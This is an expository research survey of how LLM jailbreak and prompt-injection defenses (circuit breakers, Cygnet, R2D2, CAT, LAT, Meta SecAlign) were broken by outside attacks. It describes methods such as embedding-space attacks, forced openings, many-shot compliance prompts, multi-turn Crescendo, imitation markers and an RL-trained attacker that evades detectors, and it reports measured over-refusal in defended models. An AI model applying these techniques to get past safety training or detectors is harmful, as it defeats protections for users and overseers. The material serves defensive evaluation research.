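The first change was to replace the original attack's ordinary gradient descent with signed steps. Ordinary gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its gradient, and Schwinn and Geisler found the results very sensitive to the learning rate, the constant that scales these moves. With a learning rate of 0.1, a number with a gradient of 10 moves by 1, while one with a gradient of 0.0001 moves by 0.00001. The same learning rate can therefore be too large for some numbers and too small for others. Signed steps move every number by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose that amount.

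The second change was to the attack's starting point, which is often a row of identical punctuation marks. In the experiments for *Soft Prompt Threats*, which cover the same two defended models, this often made the model repeat a single character. The researchers started instead from the vectors of a few ordinary sentences urging the model to cooperate, and kept the first version they wrote. A poor starting point is especially misleading with circuit breakers, because the defense is supposed to produce nonsense. If the attacker's vectors cause the nonsense instead, the judge still records a failed attack, even though the defense didn't cause the failure.

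The third change was to judge up to 20 responses per request and count the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

| Version of the attack | ASR on Mistral + RR | ASR on Llama-3 + RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Signed steps and a meaningful starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Both, with up to 20 judged responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The middle row is the clearest evidence against the original figures. Its attack is still scored on one response per request and uses no more computation than the original attack, yet the ASR is more than three times as high on one model and more than five times as high on the other. The original figures came from a weak attack, much like those in the first evaluation of Sabre. Schwinn and Geisler thanked Zou and colleagues for releasing the code and weights, which allowed them to run the test with little effort.

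### How much 20 tries explain

The last row is harder to interpret because of the extra tries. If tries are independent, a 20% chance of success per try becomes about 99% over 20 tries. Twenty independent tries would also raise the original attack's success rate from 15.7% to 97% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 87% on Llama-3, without any improvement to its method.

Real tries are not independent. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, the 20 responses for each circuit-breaker model come from a single 2,000-step attack, sampled every 100 steps. The vectors at step 1,100 are built from those at step 1,000, so if one response fails, the next is likely to fail for the same reason. Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance per try on half of the requests and no chance on the other half. Its average per try is again 20%, but 20 tries succeed on only 50% of the requests.

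This makes the 100% more informative than the formula suggests. After the first two changes, about half of the requests still failed on a single response, but every one of them succeeded at least once in 20 tries. Extra tries would have achieved little against a defense that blocked those requests reliably, so the result shows that the defense did not reliably block any request in the test.

Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful and its errors are independent, it has a 33% chance of counting at least one of 20 harmless responses as a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues limited each response to 100 tokens, and they acknowledge that studies of this kind don't check whether the content is correct. An attacker who wants working technical instructions would also have to know which of the 20 responses to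 trust.

The same attack also reached 100% on ordinary models, including Llama 2, Mistral and the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Circuit breakers therefore didn't lower the success rate, though a score of 100% on every model can't show whether some were harder to attack than others. Schwinn and colleagues allowed 2,000 steps on the circuit-breaker models and 200 on the ordinary ones, so the defense may have made the attack take longer. Any such effect seems to have been small, since the attack took an average of 1.3 and 1.4 seconds on the defended models and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds on the ordinary ones.

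Another of their experiments is stronger evidence against the theory behind the defense. They trained one set of vectors on half of the HarmBench requests and added the same vectors to the other half. The attack success rate was 97.5% on the defended Mistral and 96.25% on the defended Llama-3, compared with 91.6% on ordinary Llama 2. Zou and colleagues had argued that any attack must pass through the states they had disrupted. One set of vectors got around the disruption for almost every new request, so either the training left many harmful states intact or a model can write harmful text from other states. Zou and colleagues had found that protection depended on how closely the training examples matched the kind of harm in the test.

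Schwinn and Geisler call the embedding-space threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary systems, whose users can only send text. Their result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand embedding-space attacks. Checking the 2.5% attack success rate reported for GCG on Llama-3 required a separate test.

### Confirm Labs' tests

Confirm Labs, a research group that develops attacks on language models, ran such a test in mid-July, a few days after the release. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, its researchers call the method exciting and report three weaknesses in the Llama-3 version.

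The first test used harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 prompts for measuring over-refusal, the rejection of requests that a model should answer. Many of them mention something that sounds dangerous without asking for anything harmful. On a random sample of 200, ordinary Llama-3 refused 4% and the version with circuit breakers refused 38.5%. For example, the defended model would not list commonly overlooked tax deductions because it treated the question as one about tax evasion. It answered a question about avoiding misunderstandings with the police in disconnected word fragments, which suggests that the circuit breaker had been triggered.

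This is a far larger change than the rise from 2.2% to 6.2% that Zou and colleagues found on WildChat. In a follow-up, a Confirm Labs researcher got similar results on WildChat, then read the refused prompts and concluded that most refusals there had little to do with harm. For example, Claude models refused requests for fan fiction about copyrighted characters. On the OR-Bench sample, Claude 3 Opus refused only 9% of prompts. The original paper's comparison with Claude 3 Opus therefore made the defended model look less cautious than it was.

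Over-refusal also affects how to read the ASRs, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, and a developer can always lower the ASR by making a model refuse more often. But over-refusal can't account for all of the improvement. The defended Llama-3 still answered more than 60% of prompts chosen to provoke false refusals, while its ASR under prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Confirm Labs also treated over-refusal as a fault of this particular model, which a change in training might fix.

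The second weakness concerned the opening words that an attack tries to force. Confirm Labs argued that all the attacks in the original paper tried to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement. This is true of GCG, prefilling and the embedding-space attack, but the paper also tested handwritten jailbreaks and translated requests, which don't force an opening. Confirm Labs got past the defense with an optimization attack that aimed for a different opening, the first item of a plausible answer. They called the vulnerability moderate.

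A reader objected that Confirm Labs had tuned the opening on one request and then scored the attack on that same request. The reader added that someone has to write a fitting opening for each new request, and that developers could easily train against such openings. The reader would consider it a very strong result if circuit breakers forced an attacker to run GCG four times as often for each success. A Confirm Labs researcher replied that the opening had been easy to find, since it was only the fourth one tried. The researcher also doubted that training would solve the problem, because there are many possible openings and no model so far had come close to resisting all of them.

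The two sides were partly answering different questions. One success after four attempts shows that the defense does not stop every attack of this kind, but it is weak evidence about the attack success rate over many requests or the extra work the defense imposes on attackers. Neither side had measured how well training against varied openings would work.

The third test is the most relevant to products that accept only text. Confirm Labs made a version of the model that gives harmful answers, then searched for a prompt that brought the defended model's internal activity close to that version's. The search requires the weights, but it produces an ordinary prompt that an attacker could send to a hosted copy of the same model. Confirm Labs also required the prompt to read fluently, which makes it harder for a filter to catch than the gibberish that GCG usually finds. The researchers reported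 that this attack "breaks the model easily", though their summary gives no success rate.

### Cygnet

A third model, Cygnet, had the best scores in the original paper. Gray Swan made it from Llama-3-8B-Instruct by combining circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states, which the paper does not specify. Cygnet's ASR was 0.0% in nine of the ten tests and 7.9% under the embedding-space attack. It also scored slightly higher than the original Llama-3 on MT-Bench (8.21 compared with 8.05). Zou and colleagues describe the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, although the average ASR fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48.

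Schwinn, Geisler and Confirm Labs attacked the public checkpoints of the two simpler models, so their results don't directly apply to Cygnet. The results do cast doubt on Cygnet's one nonzero score, 7.9%, which came from the same version of the embedding-space attack that scored 9.6% on the defended Llama-3. Two small changes to that attack then raised the ASR on Llama-3 to 51.7%. Cygnet might have resisted the improved attack much better, but an outsider would need its weights to find out. Retraining is a poor substitute when the paper leaves out part of the recipe.

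The outside evidence on Cygnet from that summer is thin. A participant in the discussion of Confirm Labs' results cited a post on X as evidence that somebody had jailbroken Cygnet within three hours. One successful jailbreak would show that Cygnet was not immune, despite the zeros in the paper, but it would not provide an ASR or show whether the circuit breaker failed to trigger or the model recovered after it did.

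Public weights let researchers examine a model's internal states. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used the released Llama-3 weights to study how these states develop when an attacker spreads a request over several turns. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and human testers have since attacked the defense over several turns. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, including circuit breakers.

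## Adversarially trained chat models and the attacks their training did not cover

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breakers so that they would not have to anticipate particular attacks. In adversarial training, by contrast, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to refuse anyway. Mądry's group had made adversarial training work on MNIST digits, where an attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3. A chat user can type anything, so a chat model's developer has to decide which attacks to train on.

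In 2024, three teams published adversarially trained defenses for chat models. During training, one team attacked the words of the prompt, another attacked the vectors that represent those words, and the third attacked the model's internal states. Outsiders later attacked two of these defenses in ways the training had not covered, and succeeded on 75% to 100% of harmful requests.

### The training problem for a chat model

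As in the MNIST work, an inner step searches for the most damaging attack and an outer step adjusts the weights *θ* to withstand it. The search covers only a set *T*(*x*) of permitted changes *δ* to the input *x*. Resistance may carry over to attacks outside *T*(*x*), but training does not guarantee it.

For a chat model, *x* is a harmful request and *y* is a refusal. The attacker wants a particular harmful answer, whose opening is *ŷ*, so the inner step searches for the change that makes this opening most likely:

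*δ*\* = argmin over *δ* in *T*(*x*) of −log *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*)

This is the loss that GCG minimizes. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the sum of three losses:

*L* = −log *p*(*y* | *x* + *δ*\*) − log(1 − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* + *δ*\*)) − log *p*(good answer | harmless request)

The first term trains the model to make the refusal more likely, and the second trains it to make the harmful opening less likely. If the model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 10% and the harmful opening 60%, the first two terms are 2.30 and 0.92. If training moves the probabilities to 80% and 5%, the terms drop to 0.22 and 0.05. The third term is ordinary training on harmless conversations. Without it, the model can learn to refuse everything.

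### Three places to attack during training

| Defense | What the training attack changes | Limit on the attack | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Tokens added to the request | Number of tokens | Code and checkpoint |
| Continuous adversarial training (CAT) | The vectors of the request's own tokens | How far each vector may move | Code |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | Internal states at several layers | How far the states may move at each layer | Code, checkpoints and an online chat demo |

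*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) and the set of harmful requests that most later studies use. GCG needs about 20 minutes to find one attack on a model of this size, which is too slow to start afresh at every training step, so the team kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each step, they drew eight from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updated the model's weights. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training took 500 steps, or 16 hours on eight GPUs.

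The resulting model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. Mazeika and colleagues reported smaller gains against attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt. They suggested that developers might have to train against several different attacks.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with a short embedding-space attack. Team member Leo Schwinn had developed the attack that later defeated circuit breakers. CAT's training attack is more limited than Schwinn's. It moves the request's vectors a small distance in ten steps and adds no new vectors. *T*(*x*) thus contains mostly inputs that nobody could type, and the team wanted to know whether resisting them would also help against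 real text. A variant called CAPO drops the harmless conversations and compares the model with its original version to keep it from drifting.

The main advantage of training on vectors is speed, as *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also notes. Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that R2D2's training takes at least 299 times as much computation as CAPO's. But they counted 2,000 training steps with 32 attacked requests each, taking the batch size from the public code. The HarmBench paper reports 500 steps with eight requests each, which would make the ratio about 19.

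Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper. They treat the model as two parts, *f* and *g*, where *f* turns text into internal states and *g* turns those states into an answer. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input to *f*. LAT changes the output of *f*:

min over *θ* of Σ *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) + *δ*\* ), *y* )

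As in CAT, the attacker picks *δ*\* to make a harmful answer likely. The team expected training against attacks on internal states to remove harmful abilities more thoroughly, since these states represent text more abstractly than the input vectors do. They attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, and only at the request's token positions.

Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3-8B model combines latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding-space adversarial training and ordinary refusal training. The success rate of GCG attacks fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of prefilling attacks fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training alone lowered these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so adversarial training accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. The researchers describe the model as relatively hard to break, but they found some working jailbreaks by hand.

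### Attacks on R2D2 that don't look like GCG

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked the R2D2 checkpoint about two months after its release. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the model's answer 10 out of 10 as a jailbreak.

Their usual method starts with a handwritten template of rules for the model to follow, plus a string of 25 tokens. A random search changes a few neighboring tokens at a time and keeps each change that makes an agreeable first word more likely. It needs the model's probabilities but no gradients. On R2D2, the template alone had an ASR of 8%, and adding the search raised it to 12%. R2D2 therefore resisted a strong attack that its developers had not trained it on, although that attack shares GCG's layout of a request followed by an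 optimized string.

The team then wrote a new prompt containing an example of a harmful request and a compliant answer for the model to imitate. This prompt alone had an ASR of 90%, and adding a random search raised it to 100%. The best attack on R2D2 in the HarmBench tests had reached 61%, but those tests used different requests and a different judge. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the new attack worked because R2D2 had learned from its training data to refuse a request plus a suffix, and the new prompt had a different structure. They tailored the prompt to the model and reused it for every request, so the attack required little work per request.

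Xhonneux and colleagues ran their own tests on the same checkpoint. The table gives their results for R2D2, Zephyr 7B (a similar model without adversarial training) and Zephyr after CAT. All figures are percentages of 40 requests.

| Test | Zephyr | R2D2 | Zephyr + CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 75 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm that recombines jailbreak sentences) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 87.5 | 60 | 10 |
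| 64 examples of agreeable answers before the request | 97.5 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, politely reworded | 52.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

In the fourth row, examples of compliance worked even better on ordinary Zephyr than on R2D2, so adversarial training probably did not create R2D2's weakness to them. The training blocked GCG but only partly blocked this attack.

CAT looks far better in this table, but its developers ran the test. With 40 requests, a score of zero is also compatible with a true rate of several percent. For PAIR on R2D2, the paper gives an ASR of 60% in the results table but 40% in the text. CAT did less well on other models. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the ASR under GCG from 87.5% to 17.5%, but under PAIR only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-Mini, the ASR under PAIR stayed at 40%.

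The team also tried the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues on two CAT models, and it never succeeded. However, they ran it with the commands in its public code and did not redesign it for CAT. R2D2 had also resisted the standard version of that attack until someone rewrote the prompt.

### What R2D2 had learned to refuse

The HarmBench paper reported only a modest loss of usefulness for R2D2, which scored 6.0 on MT-Bench compared with 6.5 for a Mistral chat model. Xhonneux and colleagues talked to the model and found a problem that such scores can hide. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data are mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands. Zephyr answered all of them before CAT and almost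 all of them after it.

The usual tests missed this partly because of the chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's. Developers typically measure safety with the template and general knowledge without it, so R2D2's safety score could come from a mode where it refused too much and its knowledge score from another. When the team asked the models 5,700 multiple-choice questions with the template on, R2D2 refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, so CAT had not fully avoided the problem. Nobody could have noticed this from the published scores alone, but a person with the checkpoint could find it in a short conversation.

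### Human testers over several turns

The attacks described so far all fit into a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack defended models over whole conversations. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. The testers attacked four defenses, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: LAT, circuit breakers with representation rerouting (RR), Cygnet, and DERTA, which trains a model to break off a harmful answer and refuse.

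At least six testers worked on each defense, through a chat window that gave them no access to probabilities or internal states. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, the procedure was:

1. One tester had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second tester started over without seeing the first attempt.
2. A reviewer checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried again, and a second reviewer judged the result.
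3. GPT-4o checked the successes that the reviewers had approved, and the team discarded any it judged harmless.

The last step removed roughly 6% to 12% of the approved successes, depending on the defense, so the human figures are conservative. The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on the three defenses with public weights. In the combined row, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

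| ASR (%) | RR | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | not run |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | not run |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | not run |
| Human testers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |

Because the weights of three defenses were public, the team could test them with the same base model, requests, attacks and judge. The developers' papers had used different requests and judges. RR and LAT had similar attack success rates under automated attacks, 8.3% and 10.0%, a difference of four requests out of 240. But the human testers broke LAT on 57 more requests than RR. For Cygnet, the team had access only to Gray Swan's hosted interface and cited the zeros from the original paper for comparison.

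RR therefore held up best against human attackers, while RR and LAT did about equally well against automated single-turn attacks. Part of RR's lead may come from its tendency to refuse too much, which Confirm Labs had measured. Testers said that certain words made the model produce nonsense, forcing them to restart the conversation, and one said that ordinary medical questions could have the same effect. The ranking omits R2D2 because Li and colleagues excluded defenses trained against one particular attack, and it omits CAT because they did not test it.

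The study has no human result for Llama-3 without a defense, so it can't show how much any of the four defenses helped. One tester thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than normal Llama 3. The gap between human and automated attacks also has several possible causes. The human testers adapted to each defense and sent as many messages as they liked within the time limit, and sometimes a second or third tester also tried, while the automated attacks ran with default settings. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, but nobody had asked the testers to try in one. Li and colleagues propose a future experiment that limits testers to a single turn.

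### Why a gradual conversation gets through

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) supply part of the missing comparison in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and builds on the model's own replies until it reaches the harmful request. A second model carried out 20 attacks for each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attack. Circuit breakers, the defense that had done best with human testers, lowered the attack success rate on Llama-3 only slightly, to 54.2%. The judge was also a model, and its verdicts on what counted as a success did not always match the researchers' own.

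The public weights let them look for a cause. They trained a small classifier to distinguish the model's internal states during harmful single-turn exchanges from those during harmless ones. It was right on 99.9% of new single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answers from five Crescendo attacks they had carried out by hand, and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model could see.

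The answer stayed the same, but the classifier labeled fewer of its words harmful as the model saw more of the conversation. In most cases, the largest drop came with the first added turn. With the full conversation, the model's internal states resembled those of harmless text. Circuit breakers disrupt states like the ones in their harmful training examples, so they had little to disrupt in these conversations.

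Pasting the whole conversation into one message gave almost the same readings, and the attack generally still worked. The attack therefore seems to depend on the innocent context, whether or not it arrives in separate turns. The attacker normally still needs the turns, because the model writes half of that context.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not examine LAT, but its training suggests a similar weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on single harmful requests and changed the model's internal states only at those requests' tokens. The training attack could push those states in any direction within its limit, but a conversation that never states its goal outright is still very different from the training data.

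Developers could widen *T*(*x*) to include conversations. Partly for this purpose, Li and colleagues published 537 of their successful attacks, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing the models' answers and the most sensitive material. The R2D2 results suggest testing a model trained on these attacks with conversations that follow a different pattern.

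## Meta SecAlign, released so that others could attack it

In July 2025, researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, released two language models trained to resist prompt injection. In *Meta SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) say they released the models so that attacks and defenses could develop together in open research. That October, a team that included two of the developers raised the attack success rate (ASR) on the larger model from 1% to 99% in one benchmark.

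### The developers' argument for release

Chen and colleagues think model-level defenses, which train resistance into the weights, work better than detectors and other safeguards around a model. When they released their models, the commercial systems with model-level defenses, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, were proprietary. Outsiders could not retrain these defenses to compare them fairly with new ones, or run gradient attacks, which require the weights.

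The team ran into the comparison problem in its own tests. The commercial models treat only the output of a tool, such as a web search, as untrusted, so the researchers had to create a dummy tool that returned the test data. When they moved the data into the tool's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on AlpacaEval2, a test of answer quality, fell from 69.0% to 44.6%. They suspected that the tool-based design caused the drop but could not check because the model is proprietary.

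Meta released the code, the complete training recipe and the weights of two models, Meta-SecAlign-8B and Meta-SecAlign-70B. They are versions of public Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Training took seven hours on eight GPUs for the larger model and less than an hour for the smaller one, so a well-equipped university group could repeat it.

The July 2025 paper licensed the models for non-commercial research. The download page for the smaller one, *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, now describes it as ready for commercial use, though downloading it requires a legal name, date of birth and organization. Commercial use makes the release riskier than one limited to research. By the February 2026 version of the paper, they had about 16,000 downloads, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many people attacked the models.

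### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Meta SecAlign extends the chat template with a labeled section for untrusted data, separate from the user's request. An application puts a retrieved web page or email there, and a filter deletes any special markers an attacker might have added to fake the end of the data.

The model still has to learn what the new label means. Chen and colleagues built 19,157 training examples from a public collection of instructions, many of which come with data to work on:

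1. They took an instruction with its data and inserted an unrelated instruction from the same collection at the beginning or end of the data.
2. They gave the undefended model the original instruction with clean data and kept its reply as the preferred answer.
3. They gave the undefended model the inserted instruction and kept that reply as the rejected answer.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes one answer more likely relative to another:

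*L* = −log σ( *β* [ log( *π*(*y*₊|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₊|*x*) ) − log( *π*(*y*₋|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*₋|*x*) ) ] )

Here *x* is the input with the planted instruction, *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the rejected one. *π* is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and *π*₀ is the probability that the undefended model assigns to it. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The team set *β* to 0.1.

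In one version of the paper's example, the user asks for a shopping list, the data is a soup recipe, and the planted instruction is a request for the benefits of yoga. The preferred answer is the shopping list and the rejected answer is about yoga. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the shopping list twice as likely and the yoga answer a million times less likely, the bracket becomes 0.69 + 13.82 = 14.51, and the loss falls to 0.21. A 50-token answer becomes a million times less likely if each token becomes only about a quarter less likely.

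The training method addresses two problems with SecAlign, an earlier defense from an overlapping team. SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so a model could learn to ignore whatever came last, including the last step of a real recipe. It also took its preferred answers from the collection, which an old OpenAI model had written. When Chen and colleagues trained the 70B model on those answers, it completed only 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark for AI agents. When they trained it on its own answers, it completed 84.5%.

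In an adaptive test, the version trained on better-written answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.8%, compared with 6.4% for the version trained on its own answers.

### Results on fixed and adaptive tests

The February 2026 paper reports results on seven security benchmarks and a few adaptive tests. SEP, the broadest test in the table below, has 9,100 samples, each with a different planted instruction. In AlpacaFarm, the attacker only tries to make the model begin its answer with the word "Hacked".

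| Test | Attack | Undefended Llama 70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | Fixed | 99.7% | 6.4% |
| AgentDojo | Fixed | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | Fixed | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | Fixed | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| SEP | Adaptive, with imitation markers | 99.7% | 6.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | Adaptive, with imitation markers | 98.1% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | Adaptive, GCG | 98.1% | 47.3% |

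Meta SecAlign's well-known attack success rates (ASRs), 6.4% on SEP and 1.9% on AgentDojo, come from fixed attacks. On SEP, a sample counts as broken if any of six standard attacks succeeds, which is stricter than testing a single attack. Prompt sandwiching contributed to the AgentDojo result, but without it the ASR was 2.3%, compared with 23.0% for the undefended model. GPT-5 did better than Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo, at 0.2%, but far worse on SEP, at 57.6%.

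The imitation markers are strings that pass the filter but have vectors close to those of the real markers. An attacker needs the model's vectors to find these strings. The defense resisted this attack just as well as the fixed ones, but GCG succeeded on nearly half of the samples.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the new recipe is much more robust than the old one against adaptive attacks. Their results support this for the imitation markers, where the ASR on SEP fell from 18.9% to 6.4% on the 70B model. Under GCG, the 70B model's ASR fell only from 53.9% to 47.3%. The 8B model's ASR was lower, at 20.7%.

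Another experiment shows that testing with only fixed attacks can make a defense look much safer than it is. The defense is a LoRA adapter whose strength a user can set anywhere from 0, which gives ordinary Llama, to 8 without retraining. At half strength, fixed attacks on AlpacaFarm had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.8%, compared with 59.1% for the attack with imitation markers.

### Attention attacks on the earlier SecAlign models

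The original paper, *SecAlign* (2024), reported that the strongest attacks succeeded on 1% and 8% of samples, depending on the model, compared with 89% and 97% without a defense. GCG had trouble reducing its loss. The researchers took this as a hint that it might be possible to secure language models against prompt injection.

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) suspected that GCG was a poor attack for this purpose. They compared it with a version that picked its candidate tokens at random instead of using the gradient. Both versions ran every candidate through the model and kept the best. Averaged over several starting points, the two versions did about equally well, so the gradient of the usual loss gave the attacker almost no guidance.

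The team found a better target inside the model. To produce each new token, a language model looks back over the earlier tokens and gives each one a weight, called attention. It does this in parallel in many components called heads, and each head's weights add up to 1. If the model paid attention only to the planted instruction, it would have nothing else to follow. The attack therefore minimizes

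*L* = Σ *w*ₕ (1 − *a*ₕ)

where *a*ₕ is the share of head *h*'s attention that falls on the planted instruction. A head that gives the instruction 30% of its attention contributes 0.7*w*ₕ. The weight *w*ₕ measures how strongly the probability of the attacker's target responds to small changes in that head's attention, and the attack ignores the least responsive three quarters of the heads. It spends 350 steps lowering this loss, then switches to ordinary GCG for 150 steps. The attacker needs the weights, and Pandya and colleagues also assumed knowledge of the entire prompt.

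They obtained two defended models from SecAlign's developers and tested them on 40 AlpacaFarm samples. They ran GCG with the same starting point, number of steps and number of extra tokens.

| SecAlign model | Extra tokens | GCG | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
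| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |

The original evaluation of SecAlign allowed the attacker 20 extra tokens. On Llama with that budget, the new attack beat GCG by only three samples out of 40. Giving GCG 15 more tokens improved its results by far more than three samples, and a real attacker who controls a web page has room for thousands. Pandya and colleagues recommend that developers report how the attack success rate grows with the attacker's token budget instead of choosing one budget.

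The results are strong evidence against the earlier models' near-zero scores, but they don't measure Meta SecAlign, which has different base models and a revised recipe. The attack also had a single easy goal, getting the model to write the word "Hacked". Stealing private data would be harder, since the attacker doesn't know in advance what the model should write.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), another outside test of the earlier models, criticized SecAlign's original evaluation for relying on one planted instruction. It used other instructions and found that adapting the GCG attack to the defense raised the attack's success rate by about 20 percentage points on one benchmark.

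Pandya and colleagues say that OpenAI's own model-level defense works on the same principles, but they did not attack it, because it is closed. Chen and colleagues had described this problem.

### Reinforcement-learning attacks on Meta SecAlign

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) attacked the released Meta SecAlign models. Two of them, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, had also worked on the defense. The attack, RL-Hammer, trains a second language model to rewrite planted instructions until the target follows them, and it needs only black-box access to the target.

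For each malicious goal, the attacking model writes eight versions. A program checks whether the target carried out the intended action with the right details, such as the correct account number, and gives a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The training then scores each version against its group:

score = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If one of the eight versions works, training pushes the attacker strongly toward it and slightly away from the other seven. When all eight fail, as usually happens at first against a well-defended model, each one's score equals the average, so the attacker learns nothing.

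Wen and colleagues got around the problem by training the attacker against two targets at once, the defended model and an undefended Llama 8B. An attack that fools only one of them earns partial credit. The attacker first learns what works on the undefended model, and some of those attacks also work on the defended one. Training only on the undefended model was not enough, because the attacker became too specialized.

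The team trained on 310 cases from InjecAgent and tested on 100 others. The table gives the ASR for each target.

| Attack | Undefended Llama 8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's plain injection | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Benchmark's stronger injection | 46% | 3% | 1% |
| GCG, with the weights | 32% | 21% | 5% |
| RL-Hammer, trained on undefended Llama only | 100% | 43% | 2% |
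| RL-Hammer, also trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| RL-Hammer, also trained on GPT-4o | 98% | 14% | 70% |

The 99% in the fifth row is a transfer result, since the attacker never trained on the 70B model. A developer who keeps a large model private but publishes a small one with the same defense may therefore give attackers most of what they need. GPT-4o also served as a practice target, at 70%, although its weights are not public.

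GCG, a gradient attack, did much worse here than in the developers' AlpacaFarm test, where it reached 47.3% on the 70B model. Making a model call a particular tool with the right details is harder than making it print one word. The black-box attack therefore beat GCG by a wide margin, even though the model's gradients were available to anyone.

Public weights still make RL-Hammer easier to run. With 310 cases, eight versions of each and 40 passes through the data, training takes roughly 99,000 attempts on each target. Wen and colleagues warn that a company might notice so many hostile queries and ban the account. In their tests, however, RL-Hammer reached success rates of 98% on GPT-4o and 72% on GPT-5 when it trained directly on those models, even though their weights are private.

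These figures come from a setup that is hard for the defender. In InjecAgent, the model has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants, while AgentDojo provides a realistic set. RL-Hammer's ASR on GPT-4o fell to 51% in AgentDojo, and the team did not report a figure for Meta SecAlign on that benchmark. The 99% is compatible with the developers' 1.9%, which they measured with a different benchmark and a fixed attack.

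Chen and colleagues suggest adding outside safeguards to a model-level defense, but detectors may not stop RL-Hammer. An updated version of PromptGuard flagged only 16% of its injections. When the attacker was also rewarded for evading a detector based on GPT-4o mini, none of the four detectors tested flagged any of its injections, and its attack success rate on undefended Llama was still 97%.

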